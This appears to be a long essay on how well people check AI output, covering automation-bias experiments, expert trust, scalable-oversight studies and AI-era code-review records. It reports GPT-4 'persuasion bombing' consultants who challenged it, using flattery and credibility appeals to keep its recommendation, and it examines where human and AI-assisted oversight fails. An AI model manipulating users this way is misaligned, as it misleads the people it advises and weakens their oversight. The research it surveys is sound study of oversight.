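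The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback on the early answers, so their result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people without feedback showed no detectable learning from an adviser's record. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task, didn't help. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so this is weak evidence about pay in general.

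Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore acted like a higher threshold for rejecting a figure. Since uncaught errors usually do more harm than false alarms, an employer who wants people to report errors should make reporting easy, even if average accuracy stays the same.

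The type of error mattered far more than any of these changes. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. One correct figure looked wrong to people who didn't know those rules, and only 21% accepted it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but this may not support telling people to be distrustful when errors are rare, because more than half of the figures in this experiment were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 35% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly rejects 25%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right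 71% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one figure in a hundred is wrong, the sceptic is right 65% of the time and the enthusiast 75%. The sceptic still catches more errors, but raises many more false alarms for each error caught than when errors were common.

Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from deferring to a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them the grade came from either an AI or another person. Silicon Canals reports that the participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece and that the suggested mark was always five. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved an eight, while others saw work with only one right, which deserved a two.

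The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes how researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the difference between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if the grade was labelled as AI-generated. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh grade one mark too low, they would leave the AI's 1.22 marks too low. The label made no statistically significant difference when the suggested grade was too generous.

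Because the work and the wrong grade were the same whatever the label, the label must have caused the difference for harsh grades. This is unusually clean evidence of automation bias, though the missing effect for generous grades suggests that teachers don't defer to AI in every situation. Their stated opinions would not have revealed the problem. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes teachers who expressed distrust of AI but deferred to it anyway.

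### From images to documents and code

The hurried key presses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment have little bearing on a baker who spends three minutes on each statement, but a decision criterion matters whenever someone decides whether something looks wrong enough to act on. Programmers apply one when they read AI-written code and choose which function to test, and the baker applies one when choosing which links to open.

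Long documents and code may be harder to check than pictures in one way. A person searching a picture for a gun or a tool knows roughly what it looks like, whereas a false sentence or a faulty line of code can look exactly like a correct one. This lowers d′, which makes rare errors even more likely to be missed. With a d′ of 1 and an error rate of 1%, a checker who minimised total mistakes would flag only about one in 50,000 errors.

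People checking text can also often look up the answer, which people checking pictures usually can't. Comparing a quoted duty rate with the official table raises d′ so much that the criterion hardly matters. The rarity of errors should therefore do more harm when people are skimming for something to check than when they are comparing a claim with its source. People still miss some errors when they compare, though. Beck and colleagues' participants accepted nearly a quarter of the figures from the wrong row or column, even with the right table in front of them.

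These experiments did not test how well people find very rare errors in an AI's suggestions. The searches with very rare targets used pictures, while the studies of people reviewing an AI's suggestions used common errors. Four of the seven figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, as was every grade in Goulas and colleagues'. Neither study tested an error rate of 1% or below, which a good AI system may have on routine tasks.

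Cost is an obstacle to such a study. To measure a detection rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 100 errors. At an error rate of 1%, participants would have to check about 10,000 statements, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. At 0.1% it would take 5,000 hours. Planting extra errors would make the study much cheaper, but people would probably find a larger share of the errors than they do in ordinary use, because errors would be more common.

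## When the output exceeds the user's expertise

In Beck and colleagues' study, participants missed most of the errors that required an understanding of accounting rules to recognise. Checking more carefully does little to help someone who doesn't know the rule.

Suppose the baker asks an AI system whether the bread counts as a domestic product under a trade agreement, which would exempt it from duty. The system answers that it does, because the bread is baked in the baker's own country. Under this agreement that is wrong, because most of the wheat comes from a third country. A baker who knew that the origin of the wheat matters would hardly have needed to ask, so a baker who does ask is unlikely to notice the error.

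Wrong answers look no more suspicious to this baker than correct ones, so in signal detection theory the baker's d′ is close to zero. If the baker flags 30% of all answers, they will catch about 30% of the errors, no better than flagging answers at random.

Users struggle to check an answer when recognising a good one takes the same knowledge as producing it. This isn't true of every task, since a person who could never have found a short delivery route can still add up its length. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with written cases. In a large Swedish trial, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. The AI marks a spot on the image, and the doctor can look at that spot again. Checking a diagnosis from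 a written case takes much of the reasoning needed to reach it. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly.

### How a novice can judge an expert

People faced the same problem with human experts long before AI. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, because they can have good reason to believe that somebody else has it. Laypeople who insisted on judging everything for themselves would often end up with worse-founded beliefs, so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone.

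If Hardwig is right, the baker can rationally accept an answer without understanding it, provided there are good grounds for trusting the source. Alvin Goldman examined what those grounds could be in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which imagines a novice listening to two experts who disagree. The novice can consider the experts' track records, credentials, interests and biases, how well they argue, and whether other experts agree with them.

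Someone who can't judge an expert's claims when they are made can sometimes still use the expert's track record because, as Goldman pointed out, claims can become easier to judge with time. A layperson can't confirm an astronomer's calculation of next year's eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

### Which cues still work

Researchers can compile a good track record more easily for an AI system than for almost any human expert, because they can put thousands of questions with known answers to the same model. Individual users see far less of a model's performance. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals were using before it had been independently evaluated. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that 88% of its alerts were false. The clinicians were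 experts on sepsis, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to count the misses.

Passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of clinical skill for an AI model than for a doctor. The introduction to a *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained physicians on kidney specialists' board examinations, but that these are multiple-choice tests. A doctor who passes such an exam has usually also learned to take a history and notice what a patient leaves out, while a model that passes may not have. Models now do well on harder tests too. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal-medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a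 302-case subset.

The baker knows that the company behind a chatbot has a financial interest in people continuing to use it. That is a reason for caution when choosing which chatbot to pay for, but it does little to help the baker judge a chatbot's claims about wheat.

These three cues help the user judge roughly how far to trust a system, overall or on a particular subject, but not which of its answers are wrong. The bad answer about wheat comes from the same system, with the same exam results and the same owner, as the correct answers around it. To pick it out, the novice needs evidence about that specific answer, so the remaining cues to consider are agreement and argument.

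A second adviser's agreement is useful evidence only if that adviser would be less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes, so counting followers adds no evidence. Suppose two AI models each get 90% of some two-option questions right. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, the chance is 6.5%. Models that learned from much the same text may well share errors, and a user who can't recognise errors can't measure how many they share.

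Goldman thought that novices who couldn't assess an expert's premises might still notice which expert answered objections better. This was never strong evidence, and it is weaker still with language models, which argue fluently whether or not they are right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI adviser won most final disagreements even when it defended a falsehood. Similarly, according to Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies found that AI that gives reasons can increase clinicians' trust, even in incorrect recommendations.

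The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians with AI advice did better overall than physicians without it, but those who saw either the model's standard output or a list of possible diagnoses did not do measurably better than the control group. An explanation may help if it gives the reader something to check, but Park and colleagues' readers missed most omissions, and leaving out the rule about wheat would be an omission.

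### Consultants who pushed back

A user who can't judge an argument can still question it and see whether it holds up. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick of what happened when professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried this with GPT-4. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment, a task the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to do badly at it. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies to 72 consultants who tried to validate its output.

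When a consultant challenged GPT-4, it mostly defended its original recommendation. It first added supporting statistics and comparisons. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its conclusion. Under further pressure, it made a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

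*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the sample size as 244 consultants, so the 72 were probably the subset who challenged the model. The study did not randomly assign consultants to push gently or hard, so those who pushed hardest may have had different conversations from the start. A count of tactics also doesn't show how many people gave in because of them.

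Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. The model's age limits what the study can show about current systems, which may concede more readily or argue better. The lack of a correct answer would matter less than it seems, because even if several recommendations were defensible, replies that keep adding support for the original one whatever the user's objection don't help the user judge it. A fuller test would compare how a model responds to sound and unsound objections, since a good adviser should keep its recommendation when the objection is unsound.

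A model that gave way to every objection would be no more informative, because the user would learn only that objecting changes the answer. Walsh reports that the researchers suggest checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output. A baker who checked outside the chat would look up the agreement itself and might find the rule about wheat.

### Do expertise and training protect people?

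*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts have less trouble with this. In the study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category of suspicion. They were shown a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

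| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time.

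If these rates held across the 40 test images, the inexperienced group would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced group would have done worse than if they had accepted every suggestion because they followed most of the bad advice and rejected some of the good.

The experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without a suggestion, so part of each drop may reflect the loss of help from correct suggestions rather than harm from incorrect ones. Sánchez notes that the AI was also simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that a system in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez describes another small study that did include an unaided comparison, in which ten professional breast-screening readers in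 Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so the AI's failure to flag a cancer was enough to mislead them.

In some tasks, experience can fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. The inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The comparison rests on 30 readings per group, but it fits the idea that experts have little reason to defer to the AI when they can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless variant.

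If users lack subject knowledge, teaching them about AI might be a substitute. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

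The physicians with clean advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since three of the six cases were the same for both groups, the difference on the cases with flawed advice may have been about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to use it.

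Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It does show that doctors with 20 hours of training on AI could still be misled by plausible errors in their own field. General warnings about AI don't give doctors the specific fact they would need to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

### Using AI to judge AI

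When an AI system writes an answer that is too hard for the user to check, another AI system could help the user check it. Researchers call this scalable oversight and have proposed several ways to do it.

In critique, a model writes objections to an answer and the person decides whether they are sound. A critic might tell the baker to look up where the wheat has to come from. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can point out its flaw. Decomposition breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that the person can make, such as whether the agreement covers bread and what it requires of the ingredients.

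All three depend on the person being able to judge the pieces, even if the whole is too difficult. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple versions of debate and decomposition with human judges. They used two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which few participants knew anything about. In both studies the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

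In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read the model's argument for each of the two answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

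| Study | What the judge had | Judge's accuracy | Model's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation with the model | 69% | 75% |
| 1 | Conversation, plus arguments for both sides | 73% | 75% |
| 2 | The model's answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| 2 | The same, plus the model's research questions | 73% | 75% |

No group beat the model, so somebody who accepted every answer would have done at least as well, with no effort. People in the first study had scored only 55% before talking to the model, so they did learn from it, but their scores rose less than if they had copied its answers.

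In the first study, each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had got wrong when Recchia and colleagues asked it directly beforehand, and 72 of them (about 38%) ended up with the right answer. But the overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. There were three times as many of those questions, so by this rough count the participants gained 72 correct answers and lost about 100 compared with the model's direct answers.

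Twenty of the 72 weren't really detections, because the model gave the correct answer during the conversation and the participant only had to follow it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. These methods depend on wrong answers coming with inconsistencies, so they may stop working if better models are wrong more consistently.

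In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, though there was no significant gain overall. The finding needs replication, but it suggests that debate could be useful where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

The second study's most worrying result is that participants were more confident in the model's answer after 20 minutes of online research than before, even when the answer was wrong and even in the group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. The baker could confirm that the trade agreement exists, that it covers bread and that domestic products are exempt, and grow more confident each time,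 without ever finding the rule about wheat.

A list of questions should prevent this, but experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored nearly 90%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but their results are a reason to test whether people judge better if they research a question before seeing the AI's answer.

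Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and think the participants did well partly because they answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy is sensible, but it doesn't show that people can judge answers beyond their knowledge, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

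Several earlier debate experiments also compared debate with an adviser whom researchers assigned the wrong side half the time. Deferring to that adviser gives 50% accuracy, which is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method did better than people who only heard a modern frontier model argue for the answer it preferred. Their models are now old and their methods were basic, so better helpers may succeed where GPT-4's questions failed. But the systems that need judging have improved too, and the fair comparison is still with deferring to the best one available.

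### Whether the helper makes the same mistakes

A helper adds protection only if it catches errors that the first system makes. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions for checking them, so a gap in its knowledge could affect the questions as well as the answers.

Suppose the first system is wrong 5% of the time and the helper never objects to a correct answer. If the helper catches 80% of the errors, an answer that passes has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If half of the errors come from blind spots that both systems share, the helper catches only 40% of all errors, and the chance rises to about 3%. The user can't tell the two cases apart, because in both they see only that the helper didn't object.

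Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but someone has to measure by how much, using questions with known answers. A hospital or a software firm could do this. The baker can do something simpler and have the helper start from different material, such as the text of the trade agreement, instead of the first system's answer. That also keeps the first answer from influencing the check.

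### When the user is the weaker judge

The judges who lost more correct answers than they gained raise an awkward possibility for calibrated distrust. If a system is usually better than its user, the user's corrections may do more harm than good. Let a be the share of the system's answers that are right, g the share of wrong answers that the user turns into right ones, and h the share of right answers that the user turns into wrong ones. The user's intervention changes accuracy by

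(1 − a) × g − a × h.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, users corrected about 38% of the system's wrong answers and changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, user intervention improves accuracy if the system is right less than about 68% of the time and reduces it above that. If the system were right 92% of the time, intervention would reduce accuracy to about 78%. People would probably defer more to a system they knew to be that good, so they would change fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones.

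In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with ordinary reference materials, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial didn't measure how often the physicians rejected better judgments from GPT-4. They may have dismissed good suggestions, but they may also have clung to a first impression or prompted GPT-4 less skilfully than the researchers did. The scores also reflected the quality of the reasoning, graded on a scale, and not just whether the diagnosis was right.

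GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer trial found that AI helped. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. So physicians can benefit from a model's advice, but this doesn't settle whether a physician overseeing a model improves on the model alone.

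Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that users' distrust often won't work as a safeguard when AI is more capable than they are. Medical Economics reports that they expect that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people and AI improved performance where the people were better and reduced it where the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues note that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which weakens this evidence somewhat. Most of the medical evidence also comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge. Two of the four have business interests in medical AI.

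Emanuel and co-authors partly blame algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate. Algorithm aversion and automation bias can both come from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the evidence for them seems contradictory. When users have a low d′, the trusting ones accept errors and the suspicious ones reject good answers.

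A weaker judge should still sometimes overrule a stronger one. A user who knows a relevant fact that the system lacks, for example that the baker's rye loaf contains sesame, has a much better reason to intervene than one who only has a vague feeling that the answer is wrong.

The user can also doubt an answer without replacing it. A baker who is unsure about the duty exemption can ask the customs office for a binding ruling. If the system's answer was right, the baker loses the fee but still ends up with the correct answer. A baker who can't tell which answers are likely to be wrong has to decide which ones to send based on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a ruling costs $300 and the system is wrong about such questions 2% of the time. The ruling is then worth buying when a mistake would cost more than $15,000, as it would on a five-year contract with a supermarket but not on a trial pallet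 of rye bread.

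## Records of checking at work

The experiments described so far lasted between a few minutes and several weeks, and in most of them researchers chose the errors. Workplace records cover years of ordinary work by people with deadlines, but they usually show whether somebody checked an output, not whether the output was right.

Some of the best records come from software development. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. The system stores each step with a date, so researchers can see who reviewed what and how long it took.

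### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and put no limit on the use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

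The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 changes in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

The table starts with 100 changes before the order and the corresponding 310 in April 2026, and applies to them the percentages that He and colleagues report.

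| What human reviewers did | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but these made up a much smaller share of all changes, as Gan's model of limited reviewing time predicts. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

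When a reviewer approves code without commenting, the log doesn't show whether they read every line and found nothing wrong or clicked "approve" without reading anything. Reviewers also have less to point out once an AI tool has caught the misspelled names and missing tests.

Calibrated distrust means checking selectively, so less human review isn't necessarily a failure. If the 99 unreviewed changes were all harmless, the reviewers chose well. He and colleagues could only partly test whether they did. They compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that people were as likely to review the ones the company had labelled as AI-written as the others. So reviewers don't seem to have checked code more or less often because it was AI-written. The study didn't measure how much harm each change could do, so we don't know whether reviewers singled out risky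 code.

### What reverts show and what they miss

The share of changes that the company later undid, or reverted, fell slightly. It should have risen if thinner human review had let many more errors through. The share also didn't rise among developers who took up AI. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as before and all changes per developer were 1.8 times as high, so there were about a fifth fewer reverts per change.

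He et al. also looked for quick repairs. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author was about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But the author was also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so the authors of AI-labelled changes seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

These results matter as much as the fall in human review. People can discover bad code without reading it when pages stop loading or customers complain. If such obvious failures had become twice as common per change, reverts would probably have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers, whose comments replaced human ones, caught as many errors as people would have, or perhaps the AI-written code had fewer errors to begin with.

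Reverts measure only the errors that somebody notices. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, so they revert 1% of changes. Later, 4% are faulty, but people read less and notice only a quarter. They still revert 1% of changes, but the share of changes with unnoticed faults has tripled from 1% to 3%. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that quality stayed the same, or that quality and attention both fell.

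Programmers repair many errors by writing another change rather than reverting the first. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than changes in general. The data don't show whether these fixed old bugs or new ones, and part of the increase may come from AI tools writing titles that are easier to classify as bug fixes. The search for quick repairs covered only two weeks and only fixes by the same developer in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code), but a security hole can last much longer than that. Programmers also don't revert code merely because no one understands it.

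He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. They also say they can't rule out more defects, more incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

### Slower reviews or thinner ones

An overloaded organisation can let its review queue grow to keep reviews thorough, or review less to keep work moving, and this company did some of both. AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to final decision. They also received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers weren't ignoring them.

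The slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment used to take more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered anyway, because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Other firms may have ended up closer to the first option. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a platform for tracking engineering work. After firms adopted AI coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Completed tasks and projects, however, didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. (According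 to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, they updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026.)

The increase in comments and revisions suggests that reviewers at these firms were still finding things to correct, though this delayed the extra work. Reviewers may also have commented more because AI-written changes were larger or worse, so the increase doesn't prove that the checking was as good as before.

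A target for merged changes may explain some of the difference, since everyone involved has a reason to approve changes when managers count them. Many of the firms Chen and Stratton studied presumably had no such target, but neither study tests this explanation.

### Public AI projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 1,278 public code repositories from 179 AI developers and 857 public AI-related repositories from larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods found no trace of coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of changes showed traces of AI. The real share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace.

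People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, much as in 2024. The rate for changes with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes.

For example, suppose one project has 20 contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written changes. Another has one contributor, and somebody reviews 40 of its 100 AI-written changes. The review rate is 60% if every change counts equally, but 78% if each project is weighted by its number of contributors, because the first project then gets 20 times the weight of the second.

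Both numbers are correct. The first better shows how much AI-written code goes unreviewed, and the second better shows what happens on a typical contributor's project. The gap seems to come from projects where a few people produce a lot of AI-written code, rather than from a general habit of accepting such code without review.

The lowest review rates were for accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, defined as any account that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. In 2024 people reviewed about half of these accounts' changes, but the rate later fell below 30%, or to about 40% if only projects active throughout the period are counted. Fleet operators' share of merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Because the definition is based only on volume, these figures are not specifically about people who run many AI agents at once, and some of the 42 accounts may have used ordinary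 scripts to make routine updates.

By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention. However, regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code (the median rose 183%), so the rate could have fallen this way even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. The line counts also include machine-generated files, which people have little reason to comment on.

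Review records can also look good when nobody understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues imagine a research team whose every change has passed review. An auditor asks what the team's software does with test runs that stop early, and the team leader answers that it leaves them out of the ranking. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI laboratories hold such interviews regularly and stop work that its makers can't explain. No laboratory has piloted this yet.

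### Why reviewers skim

Surveys offer some reasons why a reviewer might approve a change without reading it closely. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others there. The table shows how often survey respondents had certain experiences, and whether these had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI.

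| Experience | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

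Many of these reviewers knew that their checks were too shallow. Their problem was a lack of time and energy, not too much trust in AI, so reminding them that AI makes mistakes wouldn't help much. More than half (56%) felt more drained by reviewing than before. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Some reviewers also used to decide how closely to read a change by who had written it, but now even a careful senior engineer may submit code that an AI system wrote and nobody has read. One interviewee said every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work. In Lee and See's terms, the reviewers' trust has lost resolution, and if they read everything equally closely as a result, they will run out of time sooner.

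Most respondents had used AI to help with reviewing. Of those Newman and colleagues asked about its effects, 78% thought it made their reviews better and 4% thought it made them worse. But people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI for help.

Newman and colleagues did this work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so their less flattering findings are more credible. The favourable ratings of AI review, however, are only respondents' opinions. The response rate was 9%, and people with complaints about reviewing may have been more willing to answer.

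*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% had seen more changes needing review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. Respondents wanted each change to be limited and to come with a clear reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They didn't say they would reject a change simply because AI wrote it.

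These conditions are sensible because they make the author do some of the checking. But a language model can write a convincing reason and a set of tests, so both are now weaker evidence of human effort. This may be why respondents judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by their profiles or reputation. Their survey answers may still differ from what they do when forty changes are waiting for review.

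### How long checking takes

The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. That figure includes code written by people as well as by AI, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved by AI is spent checking its output.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had.

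METR also labelled screen recordings of the work. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 of the 119 minutes. Even if all of that time were extra work, it would account for only a little more than half of the slowdown.

Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast developers work today. But it shows that people can think AI saved them time when it slowed them down, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on AI and speed.

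*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt, begun in August 2025, to repeat its earlier trial, this time with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

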